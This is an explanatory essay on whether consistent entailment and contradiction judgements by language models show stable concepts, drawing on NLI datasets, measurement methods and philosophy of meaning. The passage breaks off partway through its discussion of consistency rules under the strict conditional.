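# Consistency of entailment and contradiction judgements as evidence of stable concepts in language models

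## Entailment judgements, inferential roles and the question they raise

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the sentence "Rex is a spaniel" and asks how two other sentences relate to it. The model correctly answers that "Rex is a dog" follows from it and that "Rex is a cat" contradicts it. These two answers do not establish that the model has the concept of a dog, or even that the word "dog" has a settled meaning for it. A model that had only stored the sentence "a spaniel is a dog" would also give the first answer, but might go wrong on "Rex is an animal", or on the same pair in the middle of a story. Researchers therefore ask many related questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. How much this consistency shows about the model's concepts is a harder question, partly experimental and partly philosophical.

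Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis must be false when the premise is true. The pair is neutral if the hypothesis could be either true or false given the premise, as with "Rex is a spaniel" and "Rex is asleep". Swapping the two sentences can change the label. "Rex is a spaniel" entails "Rex is a dog", but "Rex is a dog" does not entail "Rex is a spaniel", since Rex could be a poodle.

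### How people made the datasets

The three labels go back at least to FraCaS, a 1996 test suite, as Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) note in *Reverse-engineering NLI*. Early collections often had fewer than a thousand pairs, too few to train a neural network. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs.

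The premises came from an existing collection of photo captions, and about 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.

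The definitions leave open whether two sentences should be read as describing the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. If labellers never assume a shared event, almost no sentences contradict each other. If they always assume one, then, as Bowman and colleagues point out, a sentence about an appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. Captions of a single photo mostly avoid this problem because they describe the same scene. The Rex pairs need a similar assumption, that "Rex" names the same animal throughout.

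To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about 57,000 of the pairs. A pair received a "gold" label if at least three of its five labels agreed. This happened for 98% of these pairs, but all five labels agreed for only 58%. Agreement was lowest on the neutral label.

SNLI contains only descriptions of visible scenes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method to build MultiNLI (or MNLI), a corpus of 433,000 pairs. It covers ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and government reports. For each premise, they asked for one hypothesis that was "necessarily true or appropriate" in the situations the premise fits, one that was necessarily false or inappropriate whenever the premise was true, and one that met neither condition.

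"Appropriate" is a looser word than "true", and in both cases the writers were instructed to use their knowledge of the world. An entailment label in these corpora therefore records what a sensible reader would conclude, which a logician might not accept as proven. How one reads the labels affects which consistency rules a model ought to obey.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) describes the main further datasets. HANS consists of 30,000 pairs generated from templates so that simple word overlap would give the wrong answer. For ANLI, people wrote hypotheses to try to fool a then-current model. ChaosNLI adds 100 new human labels to each of more than 4,500 existing items. Researchers built HANS and ANLI largely because models could score well on the older corpora by using shortcuts, such as relying on words shared by the premise and hypothesis, or on telltale words in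 the hypothesis alone.

### Three ways to get a judgement out of a model

Researchers obtain entailment judgements from language models in three ways. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) uses all three.

The oldest method is to train a classifier. A researcher takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text, adds a small output layer with one score per label, and trains the whole model on labelled pairs. The label with the highest score is then the model's judgement on a new pair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained RoBERTa, an older and fairly small model, this way, and it matched the gold label on 87.8% of MNLI pairs. But this training also teaches the model the habits of the people who wrote the dataset, so its judgement about spaniels and dogs may reflect those habits as well as its concepts.

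The second way is to ask the model for the label. The prompt gives the two sentences and an instruction that ends, in this study, with "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction." A program extracts the label from the model's reply. This method needs no extra training and works for models that outsiders can use only through a company's servers. Mistral Large 3 scored 80.7% on a sample of MNLI, and Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, scored 71.8% on a smaller sample.

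Those scores probably understate the two models' ability, though they are well below RoBERTa's. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had new pairs written in the style of MNLI, and kept only those for which volunteers chose the intended label without seeing it. Both models scored 98.2% on these pairs. The new pairs were easier, so the comparison is rough. But Madaan and colleagues had earlier examined 40 MNLI "errors" by a large Llama model and found some room for interpretation in every one.

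The third way is to read the judgement from the model's probabilities rather than from a written reply. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher supplies the question and compares the probabilities of the permitted answers. If "entailment" gets 0.70, "neutral" 0.25 and "contradiction" 0.05, the judgement is entailment, and the researcher can also see how close the alternatives came. Madaan and colleagues used lettered choices as the permitted answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the answer words themselves, and the open model OLMo 3 32B reached 89.3% on MNLI.

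A model may favour one answer word regardless of the sentences, which can distort the result. Muse Glimmer 30B scored only 67.2% on the same data, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute to such a preference. They correct for it by subtracting each answer's average score over all the pairs before choosing the highest-scoring answer.

Comparing answer words still involves asking the model a question about two sentences. A more direct measurement could skip the question and compare, for instance, the probabilities the model gives to "dog" and "cat" as the next word after "Rex is a spaniel, so Rex is a". *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares the two kinds of measurement for grammar. The direct one uses the probabilities of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and the other involves asking the model which is the better English sentence.

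Prompted judgements and direct probability measurements need not agree. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Hu and Levy, which found that models' answers to questions about language diverge systematically from their underlying probabilities, and diverge more as the prompt moves further from plain next-word prediction. However, in tests of scalar inferences, such as inferring "not all" from "some", *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompted judgements were generally more accurate than direct probabilities, although the best prompt varied from model to model.

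Neither result concerns NLI labels, but the same difficulty applies to them. If a model's probabilities support the inference from "spaniel" to "dog" but its prompted answers don't, there are two patterns of inference for one word, and the data don't show which is the model's own. A report that a model "judges" one sentence to entail another is therefore incomplete unless it states how the judgement was measured.

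### Inferential role and stable concepts

The inferential role of a word or concept is the pattern of inferences it takes part in: what supports it, what follows from it and what it excludes. For example, "Rex is a spaniel" supports "Rex is a dog", which entails "Rex is an animal" and excludes "Rex is a cat". Each NLI label on a sentence pair containing "dog" covers one part of this pattern. On some theories of meaning, having the concept of a dog means having mastered enough of the pattern, which is why entailment judgements could be evidence about concepts.

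*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes the same idea in terms of a speaker's commitments. Someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France also commits to other propositions, such as that Paris is a city in France, and cannot coherently deny them.

Here, a concept is stable for a model if its inferential role stays the same across tasks, wordings and contexts that do not change the meaning. Some contexts do change it. If a story makes clear that Rex is a china ornament, a model can reject the inference from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal" and still have a stable concept of a dog. The concept is unstable if the model accepts the inference in a quiz but rejects it in a letter to a vet.

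*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether concepts are stable across tasks by checking whether a model's judgements as an evaluator match what it produced as a generator. Over 491 concepts and ten models, agreement varied systematically with the model and the kind of test.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to write logic proofs in which each step states that one formula follows from a few others. They then took a faulty step from each logically flawed proof and asked the model that had written it whether the step was valid. Nine leading models rejected every one of their own faulty steps and rated the errors as elementary. So a model can treat a formula as following from others while writing a proof, but deny that it follows when shown the step alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this as a failure to use a competence that the models do have. One could also read it as a sign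 that "if" and "or" have one inferential role when these models write proofs and another when they check them. The finding alone doesn't show which reading is right.

This matters in practice to interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Suppose they find a pattern of internal activity that appears when a text is about dogs, and label it "dog". The label helps them predict what the model will do only if the pattern plays the same role from one text to the next. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) also link self-consistency to interpretable AI, and find that smaller models are highly inconsistent even when comparing points on a line. However, they study contradictions in a model's reasoning rather than what its words mean.

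### Accuracy, consistency, repeatability and having a concept

Accuracy is the share of single answers that match the correct label. Answers are consistent when they follow the rules by which labels on some pairs require or exclude labels on others, whether or not the answers are correct. Suppose a model answers that being a spaniel entails being a dog and that being a dog entails being an animal, but that being a spaniel does not entail being an animal. At least one of these answers is wrong, and we can tell without knowing anything about spaniels. A model that swapped "dog" and "cat" throughout would get the Rex questions wrong without ever contradicting itself.

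Real systems show both kinds of gap. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 question families, each with a base question and four logical or grammatical reworkings of it. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five answers right in only 60.3% of the families. If the reworkings had been as easy as the base questions and errors had been independent, it would have got all five right in about 95% of the families. However, the measure mixes consistency with correctness, since a family with five wrong answers would count as inconsistent even if those answers were consistent with each other.

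The opposite gap appears in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests models that act as judges by giving a verdict and a written rationale. An NLI system identified which verdict each rationale implied. When the judge's verdict differed from the human one, the rationale still supported the judge's verdict 65.8% of the time.

Repeatability is a more basic property, meaning that a system gives the same answer when it gets the same input again. It can fail because many systems pick each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the system should always take the most probable token, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes makes the output deterministic in theory. In practice, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats with GPT-4o-mini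 at that setting, and in about 9% with a small Llama model. The outputs were free text, so many of them may have differed only in wording. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) mentions two possible causes: the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers, and small differences between the servers that handle the calls.

The risk is greatest when the model gives different labels similar probabilities. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), models whose probabilities lie near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to this kind of noise. A model that gives "entailment" a probability of 0.99 for the spaniel pair will almost always choose that label again, but it may switch to another if the probability is only 0.51.

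Perfect repeatability is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "entailment" to everything has it. But poor repeatability undermines a consistency test, because two conflicting answers may be random samples from one distribution that gives both substantial probability. A careful study therefore measures correctness, repeatability and stability under rewording separately. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) do this in *MCJudgeBench*, where models judge whether a text meets a list of requirements. They scored correctness at temperature zero, then counted how often a verdict changed over five identical runs at a higher temperature, and how often it changed when they reworded the prompt or the text. The more accurate judges were not always more stable, and letting a model reason first improved its correctness without making it uniformly more stable.

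The claim that a model has a concept is a hypothesis about why it gets the accuracy and consistency scores it does. Competing explanations include stored facts or a fixed preference for one answer. High accuracy and consistency across many contexts make the hypothesis more plausible, but only given some account of what having a concept consists in. A lapse does not refute it, since a person who knows what a dog is can still be confused by "it is not the case that Rex is not a dog".

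## From consistent judgements to concepts: the philosophical argument

Conceptual role semantics is one account of what having a concept consists in. According to this theory, a word or thought has its meaning because of the part it plays in someone's thinking, especially in inference. If that is right, a researcher can argue from consistent entailment judgements to concepts in four steps:

1. The inferential role of a concept determines, at least in part, which concept it is.
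2. To have the concept is to be disposed to make the inferences in that role.
3. A model whose entailment judgements are consistent displays that disposition.
4. Therefore, consistent judgements are evidence that the model has the concept.

The conclusion is that consistent judgements are evidence of stable concepts, not proof of them, so the argument can still hold if its premises have some exceptions. Philosophers developed most of the objections with human speakers in mind, decades before there were language models to test.

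### Meaning as a role in inference

Chalmers, in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, traces the theory to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) discusses one of Sellars's examples, the inference from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit". A logician may treat it as an argument with a missing premise, "all apples are fruit". Sellars counted it as a good inference without that premise, and called such inferences "material". The step from "spaniel" to "dog" is also material, as are most entailments in the NLI corpora.

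The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* illustrates the theory's appeal with the concept of red. A simple device can respond to every red thing without having the concept. Someone who has the concept also knows that a red thing is coloured and that it isn't blue.

*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) adds an example from physics. Students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because nobody can define these words without using others from the same group. Block also includes in a thought's role the effects it would have had in other circumstances, so the answers a person or model has actually given are never the whole role.

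Defenders of the theory disagree about how far a role extends. In one version it stops at the sense organs and muscles, and a separate theory explains reference, the relation between a word and the things it stands for. In Gilbert Harman's version, roles extend into the world, so the role of "dog" would include seeing a dog and calling it over. A text-only NLI test covers only inferences between sentences, so on Harman's version even a perfect score would leave part of the role untested. Block calls the approach a framework rather than a theory because its defenders have not agreed on which connections count or on whether systematic mistakes help determine meaning.

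### A conceptual role for language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied conceptual role theory to language models. Critics had argued that a model trained only on text cannot know what words mean, because it has no contact with the things they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference doesn't determine meaning for people either. We can imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that exist only online, and nobody has considered everything that could be a stamp. They argue that the concept depends on its relations to other concepts. For example, you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. A model that assigns high probability to these connections has, on their view, acquired part of the concept's role.

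They expect text to carry this information because human concepts shaped the text, just as people can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's path because gravity shapes that path. They also suggest that entailments between sentences often correspond to patterns in thought, so a model that captures how sentences relate might also capture how thoughts relate. This suggestion is the closest they come to the argument from consistent judgements.

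However, the roles they have in mind are relations among a model's internal states. They hold that one has to examine how these states relate to each other to tell what a model means, and that its architecture, training data and training objective are not enough. Entailment labels are outputs of those states, so two models could give identical labels about dogs even if one derived them from connected states and the other looked each one up in a separate store. On this theory, consistent labels are indirect evidence, and studies of a model's internal workings bear on the claim more directly.

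Piantadosi and Hill also treat meaning as a matter of degree. People had a concept of water before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and the discovery enriched it. A model could likewise have part of the concept of a dog, and testing it on twenty inferences would support a claim about those twenty parts of the concept's role.

### Which inferences make a concept what it is

Suppose Rex's owner learns that spaniels often get ear infections. From then on she infers from "this dog is a spaniel" that its ears need checking. If every inference is part of a concept's inferential role, her concept of a spaniel has changed. This is the problem of holism, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised against the theory in the early 1990s. No two people share all their beliefs, so no two people would share a concept, and nobody could learn anything about spaniels without changing their concept of one. A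 model's concepts would also change whenever it took in a new fact from its prompt, so there would be no stable concepts to find.

The usual remedy is to say that only some inferences are constitutive, meaning that they make a concept the one it is. These would include the step from "dog" to "animal" but not the step from "dog" to a claim about ear infections. The obvious candidates are analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone. But W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that no statement is immune to revision in light of experience, and many philosophers concluded that there is no real distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact.

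The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if there is no fact about whether "all bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic, there is no fact about whether "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. Without facts about synonymy, it is hard to see how there could be facts about meaning at all. So every theory of meaning needs some version of the analytic-synthetic distinction, and conceptual role semantics is no worse off than its rivals.

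Philosophers have other ways to choose the constitutive inferences. According to Block, Christopher Peacocke picks the ones that thinkers find compelling without further argument, and Paul Horwich picks the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Some philosophers require only similar roles, not identical ones, for two people to share a concept. Critics object that we can't count the inferences two people share without already knowing that those inferences contain the same concepts. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport accepts holism and identifies an expression's meaning with its role in the complete system of expressions.

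Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models support Quine's side. A model's training text contains both "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous", with nothing to mark one as a truth of meaning and the other as a claim about cows, and the model learns both through the same process. But children also hear both kinds of sentence unmarked, and a single learning process can still produce two kinds of result. Researchers could test for this difference by telling a model that all the brown cows in a story are gentle, or that a bachelor in the story has a wife. The model might give up the inference to danger in the first case, but respond in the second that the man isn't a bachelor.

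How to interpret a failed consistency test depends on which inferences it uses. NLI labels rest partly on world knowledge, so the corpora mix constitutive inferences with ordinary beliefs. If a model changes its answer about whether spaniels get ear infections, the change may only be in its beliefs about spaniels, not in its concept of a spaniel. A change in its answer about whether spaniels are animals is much harder to explain that way.

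### Wrong inferences and inconsistent concepts

Premise 2 ties having a concept to a disposition to make the right inferences. In 1979, Tyler Burge described a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient accepts something that the concept rules out. Yet it seems natural to say he has a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about some other condition. On Burge's view, the way the medical community uses the word helps determine what the patient says and thinks, so long as he defers to the experts.

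Timothy Williamson's example is "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. According to one inferential account, people who use the word infer "he is a Boche" from "he is German", and "he is cruel" from "he is a Boche". Most people reject both inferences but still understand the word, which is why they find it offensive.

A defender can weaken premise 2 so that having a concept requires only making enough of the right inferences and being ready to accept correction. A single error is then weak evidence that someone lacks the concept. But the arthritis case also raises a problem for using consistency as evidence of concepts. If the patient believes that arthritis can occur anywhere in the body, his answers about thighs, knees and hands may be as consistent as his doctor's, and we would have to check their accuracy to detect his misunderstanding.

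Researchers disagree about whether a model can defer to experts as the patient does. According to Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Patrick Butlin treats such deference as a criterion of understanding. A system that learns that experts exclude something from a concept must be disposed to exclude it too. Butlin argues that chatbots can meet this criterion, while Søgaard thinks plain language models meet it as well, with the writers of their training texts as the experts. One could test for deference by correcting a model about arthritis and then checking its answers to related questions.

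In other cases the concept itself may be at fault. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk" in 1960 to show that rules of inference alone don't create a meaning. Its first rule lets one infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, for any sentences *p* and *q*, and its second lets one infer *q* from "*p* tonk *q*". One can therefore infer "grass is green tonk grass is not green" from "grass is green", and then infer "grass is not green".

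Nuel Belnap replied that "tonk" has no meaning, because a new word must not let people derive conclusions in their old vocabulary that they couldn't derive before. If Belnap is right, a word needs a kind of consistency to have any meaning, which would support the argument. Kevin Scharp, however, holds that some meaningful concepts are inconsistent, including truth, which leads to contradiction in sentences such as "this sentence is not true".

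In *Bad Concepts, Bilateral Contents*, Deigan (2022) explains this idea with Scharp's artificial word "rable". By definition, every table is a rable and no red thing is a rable. The word works well for brown tables and red sofas, but a red table both is and isn't a rable. Given "this is a red table", a model that had learned the word perfectly should label "this is a rable" as both an entailment and a contradiction. An NLI test accepts only one label, so the model would look inconsistent.

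A concept can therefore be stable without being consistent, if its role contains the same conflict every time. Herman Cappelen argues that only philosophers who believe in constitutive rules can make sense of inconsistent concepts. Deigan disagrees, because one can specify separately which facts would make a sentence true and which would make it false, without mentioning rules of inference. Either way, a conflict in a model's answers about "true" may come from the word itself. This explanation does not work for "dog", whose ordinary use does not seem to generate contradictions.

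### What a finite record of answers leaves open

Even a perfectly consistent record of answers is finite. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "+". In Block's version, a speaker could mean a function that gives 5 for 57 and 65 but matches addition everywhere else. Similarly, a model might pass every test on "dog" and still use the word differently in letters to a vet.

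Language models allow a partial reply. A model's weights determine its probabilities for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried, and researchers can sample as many inputs as they like. If they find no exceptions in 3,000 randomly chosen pairs, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand pairs of that kind are exceptions.

Mistakes pose a harder problem. If the researcher does find an odd answer in a letter to a vet, it could be a wrong answer about dogs or a right answer involving a slightly different concept. The model's disposition to give that answer doesn't show which it is. Some philosophers appeal to dispositions to correct earlier answers, but others wonder whether two speakers who meant different functions might share those dispositions too.

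This is less of a problem for a claim about evidence than for a theory of what meaning is. We accept that a child has learned addition after a finite number of sums, although an odder rule would fit those sums too. Kripke's argument also applies to people as much as to models. It gives a special reason to doubt models only if something besides dispositions settles what people mean, and models lack it. One candidate, from Robert Brandom's theory, is the norms of a social practice.

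### Inferential roles as social norms

Brandom (2025) holds in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* that the content of a sentence lies in its role as a premise and conclusion. Brandom takes this role to consist of norms about what speakers ought to infer or may infer, regardless of what they tend to infer. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment. Brandom (2018) says speakers have to know what else a claim commits them to, what would entitle them to make it, and what is incompatible with it. On this view, the odd answer about dogs is a mistake if it breaks the rules of the practice, however strongly the speaker is disposed to give it.

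In *An Inferentialist Approach to Semantics*, Peregrin (2008) compares words to chess pieces. A piece is a bishop because of the rules of chess, not the wood it is made of. A parrot that repeats "The sky is blue" produces the same sounds as a person, but it isn't making a move in the game of language.

Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's theory suits language models because models learn material inferences from how people use words, without anyone programming in the rules of logic. Since Brandom explains content through public norms, they see no need to decide whether a model has mental states such as intentions. They link the normative side of the theory to the training of chatbots, in which people rank a model's replies and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. They concede that a text-only model fits only an extreme version of inferentialism that leaves out perception. Brandom's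 own version can include perception, and a model that takes in images as well as text might fit it.

The central dispute is whether ranked replies amount to norms that bind the model. Sambrotta (2026), in a commentary on the article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", denies that they do, on the grounds that following a rule is different from merely behaving in accordance with it. When children learn to talk, other people treat their claims as right or wrong and expect them to answer for what they say. In Sambrotta's view, feedback to a model changes only the statistics of its output. Chatbots offer reasons and withdraw claims when challenged, but Sambrotta regards this as a simulation of assertion.

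On this view, no consistency score could show that a model has concepts, because outputs alone never establish understanding. But it is hard for Sambrotta to say what a model would have to do differently. A model that withdraws one of two conflicting answers when someone points out the conflict does at least part of what a speaker does in answering for a claim. If the missing part is that nobody holds the model responsible, the gap lies partly in how people treat it. Leighton raises the same issue in *Do LLMs Speak?* by asking whether a model that answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris" has said something.

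### Reference and intentions

Other critics think that a pattern of inferences cannot amount to meaning without a connection to the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by listening in on a conversation between two people on land. It might use "coconut" perfectly in sentences and pass a consistency test, but still be unable to pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks parts of the concept's role, such as what coconuts look like, but hold that it has others.

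In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example, a liquid on a distant planet looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there accept the same inferences about "water" as we do, yet their word refers to a different substance. A theory that treats internal role and reference as separate factors of meaning can accommodate this, but then consistent judgements are evidence only about internal role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism needs some interaction with the world, as when somebody points and says "this is a cat".

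A model might, however, get its reference from the people who wrote its training text. We can refer to the mathematician Peano or to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived either, because we belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in much the same way.

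Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", only the speaker's intention settles whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend the point to all language, since any string of marks could have many meanings. Even borrowing a name from other people requires an intention to use it as they do. They argue that models have no such intentions, because training teaches them only to predict tokens. They add that a model represents the word "bat" with the same vector (a list of numbers) in both senses.

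That last claim is true of the vector a model starts from. But as Arai and Tsugawa explain, current models then compute different representations of a word in different contexts, so "bank" has one representation in a passage about a river and another in a passage about finance. This removes one reason for denying that models have intentions, though it doesn't show that they do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also respond to conceptual role semantics. The role of "and" is to let one infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* and *B*, and each part from "*A* and *B*". They grant for the sake of argument that this role gives "and" its meaning and that models conform to it. But an electronic AND-gate, whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, has the same structure and doesn't express the concept of conjunction. A model's "and" would express that concept only if the sentences it joins had content, and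 they deny that these sentences do.

So Hattiangadi and Schoubye's AND-gate example depends on their earlier argument that the sentences have no content. It also uses one of the simplest possible roles. The role of "dog" links it to animals, barking, leads and vets, and far fewer systems would share all of that structure by accident. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that any structure, however rich, leaves many interpretations open. On their view, readers supply the meaning themselves and often learn true things by doing so.

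### What consistency can show on each view

Language model researchers have also been divided. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Søgaard sorts the main views into five positions, which differ over whether models have inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) and referential semantics (what the text is about). The last column below applies each position to consistency tests.

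| Position | What models have | What consistent judgements can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Syntax only | Patterns of word forms, without meaning | Skill with those patterns |
| 2. Inferential semantics only | Meaning that lies in relations between expressions | A stable inferential role, and so a concept in the only sense available to a model |
| 3. Reference through internal structure | Inferential roles, plus reference where internal structure matches the world | A stable role; reference needs separate evidence of a match |
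| 4. Reference through communication | Inferential roles, plus reference inherited from human speakers | A stable role; reference depends on the history of the words |
| 5. Reference for chatbots only | Inferential roles, with reference only after learning from human feedback | A stable role in any model; reference depends on the type of training |

Søgaard places Bender and Koller in position 1, Piantadosi and Hill in position 2, Mandelkern and Linzen in position 4 and Butlin in position 5. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closest to position 1. Søgaard defends a sixth position, in which all language models have both kinds of semantics and reference has both internal and external sources.

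Søgaard's argument against position 1 is that models are too small to have memorised all their training text, so they must generalise. To infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, a system has to know that cars are vehicles. But a model can also produce the correct label without memory or knowledge by exploiting a telltale word in the hypothesis, as many did on the older NLI corpora. High accuracy on entailment tests is therefore weaker evidence against position 1 than Søgaard suggests, and consistency across varied questions would be stronger evidence.

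One of Søgaard's objections to position 4 also shows what consistency tests can add. In his example, two models trained on the same text both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental link between Benny and doors. The history of the words is the same for both models, so position 4 gives no reason to say one understands "door" better. Asking the models what Anna slams, or what Benny eats, would tell them apart.

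Brandom's theory doesn't fit neatly into the table because it also raises the question of who counts as a participant in the practice. If Arai and Tsugawa are right, consistent judgements are evidence that a model has picked up the inferential norms of the people it learned from. If Sambrotta is right, they show only that its output conforms to those norms, though that would still help in predicting what the model will say next.

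## Which consistency rules should hold

Before counting a model's violations of consistency rules, a researcher has to decide which rules it ought to obey. Suppose a model answers that "Rex is a spaniel" contradicts "Rex is a poodle", but labels the pair neutral when the two sentences are swapped. These answers are inconsistent only if contradiction has to run in both directions, which depends on what the label means. Calling answers inconsistent always presupposes a logic, and logicians disagree even about sentences of the form "if A, then B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* surveys accounts based on possible worlds, probabilities and a third truth value, among others.

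### The usual rules

In the usual notation, E(P, H) means premise P entails hypothesis H, C(P, H) means P contradicts H, and N(P, H) means the pair is neutral. The symbol ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then".

*Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) proposed a short list of rules, including reflexivity, symmetry of contradiction and one transitivity rule. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) used symmetry and four transitivity rules.

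| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity of entailment | E(P, P) | Every sentence entails itself. |
| Symmetry of contradiction | C(P, H) → C(H, P) | If P contradicts H, H contradicts P. |
| Transitivity | E(P, H) ∧ E(H, Z) → E(P, Z) | If P entails H and H entails Z, P entails Z. |
| Transitivity | E(P, H) ∧ C(H, Z) → C(P, Z) | If P entails H and H contradicts Z, P contradicts Z. |
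| Transitivity | N(P, H) ∧ E(H, Z) → ¬C(P, Z) | If P is neutral towards H and H entails Z, P does not contradict Z. |
| Transitivity | N(P, H) ∧ C(H, Z) → ¬E(P, Z) | If P is neutral towards H and H contradicts Z, P does not entail Z. |

Three sentences form three pairs here, and with three possible labels per pair, a model can label them in 27 ways. The four transitivity rules exclude six of these. Li and colleagues found a model that gave one of the excluded combinations. It judged that "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", and that the second sentence contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin". But it didn't judge that the first sentence contradicts the third.

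There is no symmetry rule for the other two labels, since reversing the spaniel and dog pair turns an entailment into a neutral pair.

Minervini and Riedel also list E(P, H) → ¬C(H, P) and N(P, H) → ¬C(H, P). If every pair has exactly one label, these two rules together amount to the symmetry of contradiction, because when H contradicts P, the pair (P, H) can be neither an entailment nor neutral and so must be a contradiction. Minervini and Riedel describe their constraints as "intrinsic to the human reasoning process", but whether the constraints are valid depends on how one defines the labels.

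### Three readings of the labels

Blanck and colleagues compare three definitions. The first uses the material conditional of elementary logic, on which "if P, then H" is true whenever P is false or H is true. P then entails H if P is false or H is true, and contradicts H if P is false or H is false. A neutral pair would have to be neither, which turns out to be impossible:

1. P does not entail H, so P is true and H is false.
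2. P does not contradict H, so P is true and H is true.
3. H cannot be both true and false, so no pair is neutral.

Entailment in SNLI can't just mean that the premise is false or the hypothesis is true, with contradiction meaning that at least one of them is false. On those definitions, if Rex is a spaniel, "Rex is a spaniel" would entail "Rex is asleep" whenever he slept and contradict it whenever he was awake. If he is a poodle, the pair would be both an entailment and a contradiction. No pair would ever be neutral, but a third of the hypotheses that workers wrote for SNLI were meant to be.

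The material conditional is also a poor account of the ordinary word "if". Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example "No student will fail if she studies hard". This denies, of each student, that she will fail if she studies hard. If "if" were the material conditional, the sentence would imply that every student will study hard, because a material conditional is false only when its first part is true. Holliday and colleagues point out that tests of people and language models still treat the material conditional as the standard of correct reasoning. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct answer.

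The second reading uses the strict conditional, □(P → H). P entails H if H is true in every possible situation where P is true, not just in the actual one. P contradicts H if no possible situation makes both true. The pair is neutral if some possible situation makes both true and another makes P true and H false. On this reading, "Rex is a spaniel" is neutral towards "Rex is asleep", whether or not Rex is actually asleep.

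All the rules in the table hold on this reading. The symmetry rule holds because "no possible situation makes both true" means the same in either order. The two transitivity rules that start from a neutral pair hold because P and H are both true in some possible situation. If H entails Z, Z is also true in that situation, so P doesn't contradict Z. If H contradicts Z, Z is false in that situation, so P doesn't entail Z.

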